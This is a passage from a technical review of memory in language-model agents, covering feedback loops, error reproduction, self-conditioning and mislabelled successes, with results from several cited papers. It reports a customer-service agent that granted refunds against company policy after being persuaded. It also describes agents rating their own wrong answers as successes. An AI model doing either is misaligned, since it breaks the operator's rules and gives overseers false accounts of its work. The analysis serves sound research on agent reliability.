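The subtraction can also remove the feature that determines the right action. The van's records from a single morning all share the same rain and traffic, which determine the best route. In ScienceWorld, the current goal determines whether to heat or cool, and STRATA adds tags to give that difference more weight.

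To avoid collider bias, CAMEL stores any record whose embedding is not already stored, whatever the outcome. It therefore does without the strict outcome filter that worked best in Xiong and colleagues' experiments.

At retrieval, CAMEL looks for directions in which embeddings vary more between steps than within them, and it assumes that these directions reflect context. For each retrieved record *m*, it computes

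$$\sigma(m)=\operatorname{median}_{\ell}\,|\langle v_\ell,\tilde h_m\rangle|,$$

where each *v* is one of those directions. A large value means that the record's match with the query would change considerably if the context changed. CAMEL then sorts the retrieved records from the smallest value to the largest. It removes none of them, so the model still sees a misleading record, only further down the list.

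The median can also miss a record that depends on a single shortcut. If a record scores 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 in three directions, its median is 0.1, the same as for a record that scores 0.1 in all three.

The reported results have a serious problem. With A-Mem, CAMEL raises accuracy by 7.6 points and lowers reliance on the three kinds of pattern by 19.0, 19.3 and 18.4 points. All four changes are exactly the same with AriGraph and the other two memory systems tested with this model, and on all four sets of tasks. Sixteen separate experiments would not produce the same changes to a tenth of a point, especially when a figure such as A-Mem's 61.8 has a standard deviation of 7.0 between runs. These figures can't show how well CAMEL works, and they are a reason to be cautious about the paper's other results.

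### Can logs reveal causes?

The labels "confounding" and "collider bias" are claims about causes, and the researchers based them largely on logs. For each set of tasks, they drew a graph with arrows from causes to effects. They used time order to rule out arrows from later events to earlier ones, based some arrows on recorded actions and their results, and used statistical tests to remove others. They treated a correlation between two variables as spurious if no chain of arrows led from one to the other.

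Time order can rule out success as the cause of an earlier visit to the fridge, but it cannot rule out that the visit affected success. If a causal arrow is missing only because the log does not record how one event influenced another, a real cause will look spurious.

Some of the logs were also small. The researchers found 10,545 patterns in 81 shopping trajectories, or about 130 per trajectory. They confirmed a confounder only if controlling for it made the correlation statistically indistinguishable from zero. With 81 independent cases, a remaining correlation of 0.2 would still pass that test.

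They also ran interventions. For the household and science tasks, they replayed trajectories in the simulator with one variable fixed, which gives much stronger evidence than a correlation. The household simulator also has explicit rules for what each action changes. For conversations and shopping, they had a language model rewrite the logs, which shows the model's predictions rather than what would have happened.

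The researchers couldn't hold an unrecorded cause fixed, so they substituted a recorded variable that depends on it. Even if the data point to some hidden cause, they don't show that it is a seller's marketing budget or a speaker's motivation. One reported check is also impossible as described. According to the paper, exploring in a spiral still correlated with success when the researchers held the exploration pattern fixed, but a fixed pattern can't correlate with anything.

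The labels are therefore most credible for recorded causes in the two simulators and least credible for hidden causes in the conversations and shopping logs.

### Changing the question but not the memory

Tran, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *BEYOND THE SHADOWS OF PLATO'S CAVE*, test for a shortcut by keeping the memory the same and changing the question. In one experiment, the prompt contained six example film reviews, and every positive one had the tag "[!]". The model then had to classify negative reviews with the tag and positive reviews without it. A model that has learned to judge reviews should label the first group negative and the second positive, while a model that relies on the tag will do the reverse.

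Their method, FAME, looks for this failure before the model answers. It reads the hidden state *h*, the numbers inside the network partway through its calculation, and measures how far the new question *q*′ moves it:

$$\Delta=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[h(M_{-i}+q')-h(M_{-i}+q_i)\big].$$

Here *M*₋ᵢ is the memory without example *i*, and *q*ᵢ is that example's question. If the answer should change, FAME checks whether the hidden state has moved far enough toward the right answer. If the answer should stay the same, it checks whether the hidden state has left the region typical of the remembered examples.

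The table compares FAME with a method that uses only the size of the movement. Each score is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen failure above a randomly chosen success, so 0.5 is chance.

| Change to the question | FAME | Size of movement only |
|---|---|---|
| Negative review with the tag | 0.922 | 0.078 |
| Positive review without the tag | 0.966 | 0.757 |
| Tweets instead of film reviews | 0.869 | 0.788 |
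| Software versions numbered in an unusual order | 0.762 | 0.612 |

The size of the movement is informative despite its score of 0.078, because reversing the ranking would give 0.922, the same as FAME. A large movement is a good sign when the answer should change and a bad sign when it should stay the same. Much of FAME's advantage therefore comes from using information about whether the answer should change.

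On more realistic problems in mathematics, programming and reasoning, FAME scored between 0.716 and 0.861. Without the information about what should happen, its score on mathematics problems fell from 0.779 to 0.445 when the answer should have changed, and from 0.756 to 0.559 when it should have stayed the same.

Tran and colleagues used 20 to 50 additional pairs of questions for each type of problem to find the direction of the right answer. Someone must therefore already suspect a particular shortcut and know what the model should do without it. The method also needs access to hidden states, which users of closed models don't have. The main tests used a model with three billion parameters. On mathematics problems where the answer should have changed, the score was 0.786 with that model but only 0.623 with Mistral-7B.

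The movement of the hidden state is useful because it predicts the answer. If the model's preference between two answers is a linear function of its hidden state, the change in preference is

$$\Delta_\ell=\langle\Delta,g\rangle,$$

where *g* is the direction that separates the two answers. This can reveal an error that the model's confidence does not. In two programming cases, the model was 96% confident both when it used the right library function and when it used one that no longer existed.

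However, the movement does not show that memory caused the error. FAME always includes the examples in the prompt, so its results don't show whether the model would have made the same mistake without them. In the version-numbering test, the researchers count it as a failure when the model follows its training instead of the examples. The examples have too little influence in that test and too much in the film reviews with misleading tags.

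Retrieving more examples can make a model more likely to rely on a misleading similarity. In one arithmetic test, the remembered problems all mentioned Tuesday and required doubling a total. A new problem mentioned Tuesday but needed no doubling. The model gave the right answer, 50, with one to eight examples and the wrong answer, 100, with 12 or more. More records reduce the error in the nearest-neighbour bound because chance variations cancel out, but these examples all encouraged the same mistake.

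## Feedback loops: a policy that retrieves its own past choices

In the arithmetic test, the researchers wrote the examples that all encouraged the same mistake. An agent can also fill its store with one-sided examples of its own. In this self-retrieval loop, the agent recalls an action, repeats it and stores the result, which makes its next search more likely to return that action. In Xiong and colleagues' experiments, copied errors spread through the loop, but it can also produce a strong preference for one action when no record contains an error.

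### Repetition without evidence

Suppose the bridge and the tunnel are equally good, and the van's agent starts with one record of each. Every morning it draws a record at random, takes the route in that record and stores the trip as a new record. In probability theory this is a Pólya urn, in which a player draws a ball and puts it back with another of the same colour.

The first trip is equally likely to use either route. If it uses the bridge, the store then holds two bridge records and one tunnel record, so the second trip uses the bridge with probability 2/3. Now take *n* trips, *k* of them over the bridge, in some particular order. The bridge trips have 1, 2, …, *k* records to copy from, the tunnel trips have 1, 2, …, *n* − *k*, and the whole store holds 2, 3, …, *n* + 1 records at the successive draws. The probability of that order is therefore

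$$\frac{k!\,(n-k)!}{(n+1)!}.$$

It doesn't depend on which trips came first. There are *n*!/(*k*!(*n* − *k*)!) orders with *k* bridge trips, so

$$P(k)=\frac{n!}{k!\,(n-k)!}\times\frac{k!\,(n-k)!}{(n+1)!}=\frac{1}{n+1}.$$

Every number of bridge trips from 0 to *n* is equally likely. As the store grows, the bridge's share of the records settles at a random value, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely.

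After 98 trips the store holds 100 records, and there is a 20% chance that one route has at least 90 of them. If 100 drivers had each tossed a coin, the chance of a split this uneven would be about 3 in 10¹⁷. Anyone who reads the records as 100 separate judgements will conclude that one route is far better, but the split mostly reflects which route the agent happened to take in its first few days.

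A larger initial store reduces the effect. With ten records of each route at the start, the bridge's long-run share has a standard deviation of 0.11 around one half, compared with 0.29 when there is one of each. Consulting more records each time makes the effect worse. If the agent draws three and follows the majority, one route eventually gets nearly all the records. The agent takes the bridge 65% of the time when the bridge's share of the records is 60%, and 90% of the time when its share is 80%.

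If one route succeeds more often than the other, storing only successes helps the agent favor the better route, but slowly. Suppose 60% of bridge trips and 50% of tunnel trips arrive on time, and the agent stores only the on-time trips. Leaving chance aside, the number of tunnel records grows as the 5/6 power of the number of bridge records. When the bridge has 1,000 records, the tunnel still has about 316, or 24% of the store.

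### The hot stove effect

An agent that compares outcomes instead of copying choices avoids the urn's problem but has another. Suppose the bridge always takes 30 minutes, while the tunnel takes 20 minutes with probability 0.8 and 60 minutes with probability 0.2. The tunnel averages 28 minutes, so it is the better route. The agent knows the bridge's time, tries the tunnel, and from then on takes whichever route has the lower recorded average.

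If any of the first three tunnel trips is slow, which happens with probability 1 − 0.8³ = 0.49, the tunnel's average rises to at least 33 minutes and the agent goes back to the bridge. Later runs of slow trips can have the same effect, so the probability that the agent gives up the tunnel at some point is 0.75. It then loses two minutes a day and can never discover the mistake from its records, because it makes no more tunnel trips.

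Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and would never sit on one again, even a cold one. They wanted to explain why people and organisations seem to avoid risk and resist change. Repeating successful actions can produce this behaviour even without a dislike of uncertainty, which is the usual explanation. The van's agent only compares averages, but an observer would think it preferred the predictable bridge.

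Denrell explains in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that the errors that remain are one-sided. An agent that overrates an option keeps choosing it and corrects the estimate, but an agent that underrates an option stops choosing it, so the estimate stays wrong. Denrell shows that the bias also appears in learners who choose the apparently worse option less often but never abandon it.

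Suppose many agents each take the tunnel once. Those with a quick trip take it nine more times, and those with a slow trip take it once more. The first group ends with an average estimate of (20 + 9 × 28)/10 = 27.2 minutes and the second with (60 + 28)/2 = 44. The mean over all agents is 0.8 × 27.2 + 0.2 × 44 = 30.6 minutes. All the agents recorded their trips accurately and none gave up on the tunnel, yet on average they estimate that it is slower than the bridge.

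### What exploration costs

The usual remedy is exploration, which means sometimes taking an action that doesn't look best in order to learn about it. Suppose the agent takes the route it rates lower on one trip in 20. If its first tunnel trip took 60 minutes, three quick ones bring the tunnel's average down to 30 minutes, the same as the bridge's. The agent needs 60 days on average to make those three trips, and longer if one of them is slow.

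Exploration also wastes time when the first impression was right. If the tunnel always took 50 minutes, each exploratory trip would add 20 minutes, or one minute a day on average for as long as the agent kept exploring. The agent could explore less as its records accumulate, but it would then take longer to notice if the tunnel improved. A more selective method gives each action a bonus that shrinks the more often the agent has tried it. This is the reverse of pessimism, which subtracts a similar amount.

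Exploration is valuable for the outcomes it reveals, so it does very little for an agent that copies past choices and ignores their outcomes. Suppose the agent in the urn model tosses a coin on one trip in 20 and copies a random record on the others. With *N* records in the store, each new trip reduces the expected imbalance between the routes by a fraction of 0.05/(*N* + 1). The store would have to grow to about a million times its size to halve the expected imbalance.

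### Mistaking an action for evidence

If another driver who has heard the traffic news takes the bridge, that choice can be evidence that something is wrong in the tunnel. But if the agent took the bridge because it drew a bridge record at random, its choice is no evidence about the tunnel. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) analyses what happens when a sequence model, a program that predicts the next item in a sequence, treats these two cases alike.

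Their simplest example has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box, and a model learns from many such episodes. In that data, whoever opens box 1 finds the prize. The model must then choose without knowing where the prize is, so it picks a box at random. If it treats its own choice as it would the expert's, it becomes certain that it picked the right box, even though the true probability is still one half.

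The error lies in one term of the calculation. Let θ be the hidden fact, *a* the action and *o* the outcome. When an expert who knows θ acts, an observer should update by

$$P(\theta\mid a,o)\propto P(\theta)\,P(a\mid\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a).$$

The middle term is the evidence from the expert's choice. When the model itself acts without knowing θ, the choice is an intervention, written do(*a*), and the term drops out:

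$$P(\theta\mid \mathrm{do}(a),o)\propto P(\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a).$$

The model can still learn from the outcome of its action, but not from having taken it.

In a longer example, a gambler faces five slot machines. The best one pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose the model plays machine 3 and wins nothing. If it counts its own choice as evidence, the choice favours machine 3 over any other by 6 to 1, and the loss counts against it by only 3 to 1. The probability that machine 3 is the best therefore rises from 1/5 to 1/3 after a loss, whereas it would fall to 1/13 if the model ignored its own choice.

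Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 plays with each method. When the model counted its choices as evidence, it settled on the best machine in one run and on a wrong one in the other two. In one of those two, it played machine 3 in 19 of 20 plays and won five times. When it treated its choices as interventions, it tried more machines early on and was mostly playing the best one by the end of each run. The second method is equivalent to Thompson sampling, which draws a value of θ at random according to its current probability and does what the expert would do if that value were true. BEAM's random draws from each memory's distribution use the same principle.

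The distinction doesn't matter if the model can see everything the expert saw, and it matters little if the observations nearly reveal the hidden fact. Ortega and colleagues' method for training a model to make the distinction requires an expert to indicate the right action in situations that the model's own choices led to. They described learning the distinction from recorded demonstrations alone as an open problem.

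Many memory stores can easily mix the two kinds of choice because they start with human demonstrations and then add the agent's own trips in the same format. A record that reads "heavy traffic, took the bridge" doesn't show whether a human driver chose the bridge because of something they knew or the agent copied an earlier record. If each record also identified who acted and what they knew, the agent could treat an expert's choice as evidence, but use only the outcomes of its own choices.

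### Copycats in imitation learning

Researchers found a related problem earlier in imitation learning, which trains a policy to reproduce an expert's actions. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A policy trained on images that include the dashboard can learn to brake when the light is on, because the light predicts the expert's braking very well. On the road, it fails to brake for a pedestrian because the light comes on only after braking starts. A policy trained on the same images with the dashboard hidden drives well.

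De Haan and colleagues call this causal confusion, because the policy treats an effect of the expert's action as its cause. One sign of it is that the policy performs worse when given more information. They cite an earlier experiment in a realistic driving simulator, in which one policy received the car's recent path as input and another did not. The policy with the path predicted held-out demonstrations better but drove about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions.

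Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, studied the most common version, the copycat problem, in which a policy learns to repeat its previous action. For example, a recording of 100 moments might show a car waiting at a red light and driving off when the light turns green, with one switch from brake to throttle. A policy that always repeats the previous action is right 99 times on this recording, but at a real light it would never move.

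Wen and colleagues tested for copying by training a network to predict each action from the previous nine. On all six simulated robots, the imitating policy's actions were easier to predict than the expert's. The prediction error was about three times lower on one robot and 38 times lower on another. Some policies for a running robot never started moving.

One remedy removes information about the previous action from the policy's internal representation, except what also helps predict the next action. This more than doubled a walking robot's reward, from 592 to 1,296, compared with 2,428 for the expert. It did not significantly improve the policy when it worked from images. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes this family of errors as still unsolved. Each version has needed its own fix or an expert who can answer questions during training, and no fix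 has been shown to work on another version. The paper also notes that some researchers instead blame a distribution shift driven by feedback.

These habits are in the policy's weights, so clearing a memory store would not remove them. A language-model agent can behave similarly without that training, because its prompt includes its own earlier outputs.

### Past errors in the same conversation

Long tasks are difficult even if an agent's accuracy stays constant. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether earlier mistakes also make new ones more likely.

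Models received a list of words with a number for each, then one word per turn, and had to give the running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. But even the best model in the first experiment, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Accuracy on single turns also fell as the conversation went on. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, so one wrong total did not automatically make later turns wrong.

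The decline could have come from the length of the conversation or from the mistakes in it. To separate these, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With a fully correct history, models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect, but their accuracy fell steadily as the share of errors rose. The larger models could therefore handle a long history, but their own earlier errors made them less accurate, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. They suggest it has the same source as in-context learning, since in both cases the model produces a likely continuation of its prompt.

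Unlike other models, Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering kept the same accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning didn't refer back to their earlier answers. This may be because the training rewards correct answers more than likely continuations, or because the program deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model works out each turn afresh. Prompting other models to reason step by step did not stop earlier errors from lowering their accuracy.

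Asking models to check their earlier totals helped the Gemma 3 models at first, but the checks used up the context, and accuracy then dropped sharply. Showing the model only the most recent turns worked better. This is possible for a running sum because only the last total matters, but an agent repairing software may need something it read an hour ago.

Sinha and colleagues also read descriptions of failed runs on three agent benchmarks. They estimate that about 20% of failures on GAIA, 48% on ALFWorld and 33% on WebShop resemble self-conditioning. The figures are rough because the category includes any run in which an agent kept building on its earlier mistakes, and nobody reran the tasks with those mistakes removed. Reasoning doesn't prevent every kind of copying. In Xu and colleagues' work, one agent's reasoning led it to reuse an outdated field.

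### Errors that return after deletion

Unlike a conversation, a memory store carries its contents into the next task. Suppose the van's agent has stored the mistaken rule "in heavy traffic, take the bridge". It then takes the bridge on every later trip in heavy traffic. The owners notice the mistake and delete the rule. The next time the agent summarises its trips, it finds that every successful delivery in heavy traffic went over the bridge, and it writes the same rule again.

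Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this error reproduction. An abstraction shapes what the agent does, and the agent then draws a new abstraction from the resulting trajectories. Deleting the old abstraction doesn't change those trajectories or any other abstractions the agent has drawn from them.

Their proposed design, Anti-Persistence, stores trajectories and outcomes but no abstractions. For each task, the agent retrieves similar trajectories and either reads them as they are or first writes guidance from them. This guidance is either a set of useful action patterns from the successes, a general plan from the successes, or warnings from the failures. The agent discards the guidance after the task. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that bad guidance can still affect later tasks through the trajectory it produced.

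The agent chooses among the four modes by looking up to ten similar past tasks and averaging the results of each mode, with a small deduction for the extra model call that writing guidance takes. To keep it from settling too early, the selector scores mode μ as

$$\hat r(\mu)+0.5\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_\mu}},$$

where *r̂* is the average result, *N* is the number of similar tasks and *n* is how many of them used that mode. With ten similar tasks, a mode tried twice gets a bonus of 0.54 and a mode tried four times gets 0.38. The agent also picks a mode at random 10% of the time. This is exploration for the choice of how to use memory, so it addresses the hot stove effect there but not necessarily in the agent's actions.

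The tests covered household tasks, online shopping and science experiments, each with three language models. The agents went through ten rounds of 50 training tasks and then attempted new tasks with their stores frozen. The table shows the average success rate over the nine combinations of task type and model.

| What the agent stores | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.6% |
| Trajectories | 53.5% |
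| Abstractions | 49.0% |
| Both | 49.3% |
| Trajectories, with temporary guidance (Anti-Persistence) | 59.9% |

The paper's title overstates this result. All three ordinary stores did better than no memory on average, and in 26 of the 27 separate comparisons. More memory meant worse performance only in that agents with both trajectories and abstractions solved fewer tasks than agents with trajectories alone. Even that may have a simpler cause than error reproduction, since all the stores had the same limit on how much they could add to the prompt, so abstractions took space from trajectories. The ranking also differs from the STRATA results, where exact procedures did more harm than general advice.

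Anti-Persistence did better than stored trajectories in all nine combinations, with about the same number of model calls per task (9.3 compared with 9.5). But it differs from them in that it writes guidance for each task, learns which kind to write, and discards it afterwards. A separate comparison changed only whether the agent discarded its guidance or stored it for later tasks. The table also includes success rates without memory.

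| Model and tasks | No memory | Guidance kept | Guidance discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, household | 29.3% | 26.7% | 54.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout, shopping | 33.3% | 34.0% | 46.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, household | 70.4% | 92.7% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, shopping | 36.0% | 47.3% | 54.0% |

Keeping the guidance eliminated the entire benefit of memory for the weaker model, Llama-4-Scout, and lowered Qwen3-Coder-Next's performance by three to seven points. This is good evidence for discarding guidance in these settings, but not for error reproduction in particular, because a bad rule left in the store also harms every task that retrieves it directly.

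To check whether bad abstractions lead to more bad ones, Wang and colleagues traced which abstractions had been in the prompt when the agent produced the trajectories used to create each new one. They flagged an abstraction as bad if the agent's success rate was at least five percentage points lower on tasks where it retrieved that abstraction than on tasks where it did not. In most of the six settings, abstractions with a flagged ancestor were more likely to be flagged themselves, by as much as 55 percentage points.

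This is only an association, and the older rule need not have caused the newer one. If some tasks involve a difficult type of object, agents will fail more of them whatever they retrieve, so any rule about that object will tend to get flagged, and so will later rules drawn from the same kind of task. Wang and colleagues make the same point about task difficulty. They don't report the number of abstractions in each group or how they calculated the uncertainty.

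Two smaller experiments also do not settle the mechanism. On 30 tasks in AppWorld, a simulated set of phone apps, Qwen3-Coder-Next solved 23% without stored skills, 40% with correct ones and 20% with deliberately wrong ones. The wrong skills reduced the number of solved tasks by about one, even though agents used them only once and had no chance to reproduce them. In the other, a stronger model checked each new abstraction before the agent stored it. This raised success on shopping tasks from 38.7% to 46.0% for an agent that relied on abstractions. Permanently adding the approved abstractions to Anti-Persistence lowered its success from 56.0% to 44.0%, so even abstractions that pass a check can reduce success.

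### When accumulation ends below no memory

On average, Wang and colleagues' stores still helped after 500 training tasks. In *Hippo*, Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) found a case where the benefit disappeared. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol a sequence of 450 software-repair tasks and tested it at intervals on the first 50 tasks and on 50 unseen ones. With Agent Workflow Memory or ReasoningBank, the agent at first did better than without memory, but its results declined as the stores grew. By the end, it did worse on both sets of tasks than the agent with no memory.

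Song and colleagues suggest two causes. New entries may crowd out useful older ones during retrieval, or the agent may have overrated its own work and stored faulty lessons that it then followed repeatedly. Only the second is a feedback loop, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two causes.

The paper's own system, Hippo, first has the agent attempt each task eight times with the same memory. A language model looks for attempts that failed, or that succeeded for the wrong reasons, and compares all eight to work out which decisions made the difference. It then compares the resulting lesson with similar ones in the store. If they overlap or conflict, it replaces the old entry with a new one that specifies when the advice applies.

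After 400 tasks, the agent with Hippo solved 86% of the early tasks and 82% of the unseen ones, at least 22 points more than with either of the other memory systems. Its store held 83 entries, compared with 270 for Agent Workflow Memory and 665 for ReasoningBank. A version of Hippo that added lessons but never deleted any solved 72% and 66%, a difference of only seven and eight tasks, because each set had 50. All the systems received the tasks in a single order.

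A WebArena test with the same model shows that how an agent writes and revises its lessons matters as much as how many it keeps.

| How the agent forms and updates lessons | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No memory | 64.2% |
| Summarise each attempt separately, keep everything | 61.3% |
| Compare attempts, keep everything | 70.1% |
| Compare attempts, repeatedly rewrite entries | 54.6% |
| Compare attempts, add and delete entries (Hippo) | 72.9% |

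The agent that summarised each attempt separately did worse than it did with no memory. Comparing attempts added about nine points even though the store still kept everything, so accumulation alone was not the problem here. Repeated rewriting did the most damage, which fits Zhang's results on ARC-AGI puzzles.

Several attempts at one task provide a record of what happens when the agent acts differently in the same situation, which a self-retrieval loop lacks, but they are expensive. On four of the WebArena sites, GPT-5.6 Sol without memory solved 64.3% of tasks per attempt and 73.6% at least once in eight attempts. Song and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should compare any memory system with simply trying again.

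## When the recorded success was not what was wanted

Comparing several attempts at the same task helps only if the agent can tell which ones went well. The agent judges this by the outcome label, the score or success mark stored with each action. If unwanted actions are labeled as successes, the agent will repeat them even if its records are current and its retrieval is perfect.

### Refunds that customers like

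Digital Today reports that Suja Viswesan, a vice president at IBM, described a customer-service agent that approved refunds against company policy. *Preventing agentic AI drift* (Amla, 2026) appears to describe the same case. A customer persuaded the agent to grant a refund and left a glowing public review, and the agent then granted refunds more freely. Both accounts come from executives of firms that sell AI services, but the mechanism is easy to follow.

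Suppose a shop gives refunds only within 30 days of purchase. Its agent stores each request, what it did, and a success mark if the customer rated the conversation at least four out of five. A customer asks for a refund after 45 days, and the agent retrieves ten earlier requests that also came too late. In six of them it explained the policy, and two of those customers gave a high rating. In the other four it gave a refund by mistake, and all four customers gave a high rating. Explaining the policy therefore has a 33% success rate and refunding has 100%, so the agent gives the refund. The customer rates the conversation five out of five, and the agent stores a fifth late refund marked as a success.

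The precautions against unrepresentative stores don't help here. The agent has counted its attempts as well as its successes, and the lower bounds that guard against rarely tried actions are also higher for the refund, at 39% against 0%. With a hundred times as many records at the same rates, the bounds would be 94% and 28%.

### Noise, proxies and missing rules

The remedy depends on what is wrong with the label. If customers sometimes press the wrong star, the score is merely noisy. Suppose a label is wrong with probability ε whatever the agent did. An action that truly succeeds with probability *q* then gets a success mark with probability

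$$q(1-\varepsilon)+(1-q)\varepsilon=\varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)\,q.$$

With ε = 0.1, a true success rate of 80% appears as 74%, and a true rate of 40% as 42%. The better action still ranks higher as long as ε is below one half, so collecting more records solves the problem.

More records don't help when the label is a proxy that rewards the wrong thing. Suppose a customer's headphones go silent and a reset would fix them in a minute. The shop's policy allows either a refund or reset instructions, but customers rate refunds higher. The ratings accurately measure customer satisfaction, but the shop wants working headphones at a reasonable cost, so it has to measure something else, such as whether the headphones still work a week later.

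A score can also be correct but omit a constraint. Suppose the shop records whether the agent solved the customer's problem. A refund on day 45 did solve it, and the shop does want solved problems, but only by permitted means. It can keep the label and restrict the choice to the set *A*(*s*) of actions that its rules permit in situation *s*:

$$a^*=\arg\max_{a\in A(s)}Q(s,a).$$

The agent can't choose the refund on day 45, however high it scores. Such a block works only for rules written in a form a program can check. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that selection by score favours capability over safety whenever the score leaves safety out.

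### Agents that grade their own work

Often nobody supplies a label, so the agent or a related model judges whether the work succeeded. As Xiong and colleagues' experiments with weak filters showed, such judges let wrong records into the store. Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, examine what happens when the agent also sees the grades later. For record *i*, let *r*ᵢ be the agent's own grade and *U*ᵢ the true result, each 1 for success and 0 for failure. The bias of the grade is *b*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ − *U*ᵢ, and *n*ᵢ is how often the record influences a later decision. They say that a store has an Echo Gap when

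$$\mathbb{E}[b_i\mid U_i=0]>0\quad\text{and}\quad\mathrm{Cov}(b_i,n_i\mid U_i=0)>0.$$

The first condition means the agent overrates its failures on average. Any grader that ever passes a wrong answer meets this condition. The second means the most overrated failures have the most influence, which turns a grading error into a feedback loop.

One way reuse can multiply the error is through retrieval that favours high scores. For example, a record with score *Q* might have a weight of *e*^(*Q*/*T*), where a smaller *T* means a stronger preference. Suppose a store holds 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones, and *T* = 0.5. If right answers score 1 and wrong answers score 0, wrong answers make up 10/(10 + 90 × 7.39) = 1.5% of what the agent retrieves. If the agent grades its own answers and gives them all full marks, wrong answers make up 10%, or 6.75 times as much. An agent that ignored the scores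 would also retrieve wrong answers 10% of the time, so in this example self-grading only removes the benefit of accurate grades.

If the agent retrieves records by similarity alone, their scores don't affect which ones it retrieves, but it may still give more weight to a record marked as a success. If τ(*Q*) is the weight it gives to a record with score *Q*, inflating a wrong record's score from 0 to *b* multiplies that record's influence by τ(*b*)/τ(0).

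Asadolahi and colleagues measured the bias by having models answer factual questions and grade their own answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 approved 31% of its wrong answers, GPT-5.4 approved 41%, and GPT-5.4-mini approved 54%. The figure for Claude is hard to reconcile with another part of the paper, which describes a store of 300 records in which the agent approved 144 answers and only 15 of those were right. The agent would then have approved 129 of at most 285 wrong answers, or at least 45%.

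### Why a stronger judge may not help

One remedy is to have another model check the grades. Asadolahi and colleagues argue that the checker's verdicts must track the truth and its errors must not resemble the agent's, two requirements they call the Error-Independence Assumption. They tested several checkers on the factual store, using each to lower the scores of suspect records. Before correction, the stored scores had a correlation of 0.22 with the truth.

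| Checker | Correlation with truth | Correlation of its errors with the agent's bias | Stored scores' correlation with truth afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, asked repeatedly | 0.10 | −0.03 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | −0.04 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Average of the three GPT models | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Search for outside evidence | 0.76 | 0.05 | 0.81 |

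Only the search for outside evidence helped much. Averaging the three models failed because they tended to make the same mistakes. Even when all three agreed, they were right only 21% of the time.

Why the search worked is less clear. The gains closely follow the accuracy figures in the first column, so accuracy alone could explain most of them. GPT-5.4, whose errors resembled the agent's, improved the store slightly more than repeated questioning, whose errors did not. The paper also offers a proof that the checker's errors must be independent of the agent's, but the proof rules out only checkers that share the agent's full bias or amplify it. By the paper's formula, a checker with half the agent's bias and no other errors could remove three quarters of the variance of the bias.

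### Correcting grades without an answer key

The proposed correction, LUCID, checks for signs of failure that can be detected without knowing the right answer. Asadolahi and colleagues tested it on BIRD, a set of 1,534 questions that an agent answers by writing database queries. LUCID flags a stored query if it crashes, times out or gives different results when repeated. It also flags a query that returns nothing when the question should have an answer, or that filters on a name that isn't in the question, since the agent may have copied that name from another record. LUCID then changes the record's grade from success to failure but keeps the record, so the agent can still use it as an example of what went wrong.

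Such a detector can miss many errors and still be useful. Let ρ be the share of flagged records that are really wrong, *g* the gain from relabelling a wrong record, and *h* the loss from relabelling a good one. Relabelling helps on average when

$$\rho g>(1-\rho)h,\quad\text{or}\quad \rho>\frac{h}{g+h}.$$

If the gain and loss are equal, more than half of the flags must be correct, and on BIRD 90% were. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly in two runs, each with the questions in a different order.

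| Agent | Run 1 | Run 2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 52.4 | 52.4 | 52.4 |
| Memory with the agent's own grades | 53.8 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| Memory with LUCID | 55.7 | 58.1 | 56.9 |

The two agents with memory differed only in the stored grades, so the grades must have influenced what the agent did. The 95% intervals for LUCID's advantage exclude zero in both runs. None of the agents used these checks to correct a faulty query before submitting it, though doing so might have helped more. Memory with inflated grades was slightly better than no memory, so self-grading did not cause negative transfer on this benchmark.

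The evidence that errors compound is weaker. The agent's error rate was 32% when none of the retrieved records was a wrong answer marked as a success, and 61% when all of them were. The rate rose among simple, moderate and challenging questions alike, but similar questions can still share difficulties that these broad categories don't capture.

Asadolahi and colleagues used these figures in a model of the whole loop. If the agent errs at rate *e*, approves a share ℓ of its wrong answers and approves a share *s* of its right ones, then the share of approved records that are wrong is

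$$p=\frac{e\ell}{e\ell+(1-e)s}.$$

The agent approved 76% of its wrong answers and 90% of its right ones. At an error rate of 32%, the share of stored records that are wrong, *p*, would be 0.28. When wrong records also raise the error rate, the model predicts that *p* settles at 0.45, close to the observed 0.42. The paper concludes that this feedback loop made the share of wrong records 1.6 times what lenient grading alone would have produced.

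But no agent in the experiment had an overall error rate as low as 32%. The agent without memory was wrong 47.6% of the time. If it graded itself as leniently, 43% of its approved answers would be wrong even without a loop, so lenient grading is enough to explain the observed figure.

### Shortcuts learned from past successes

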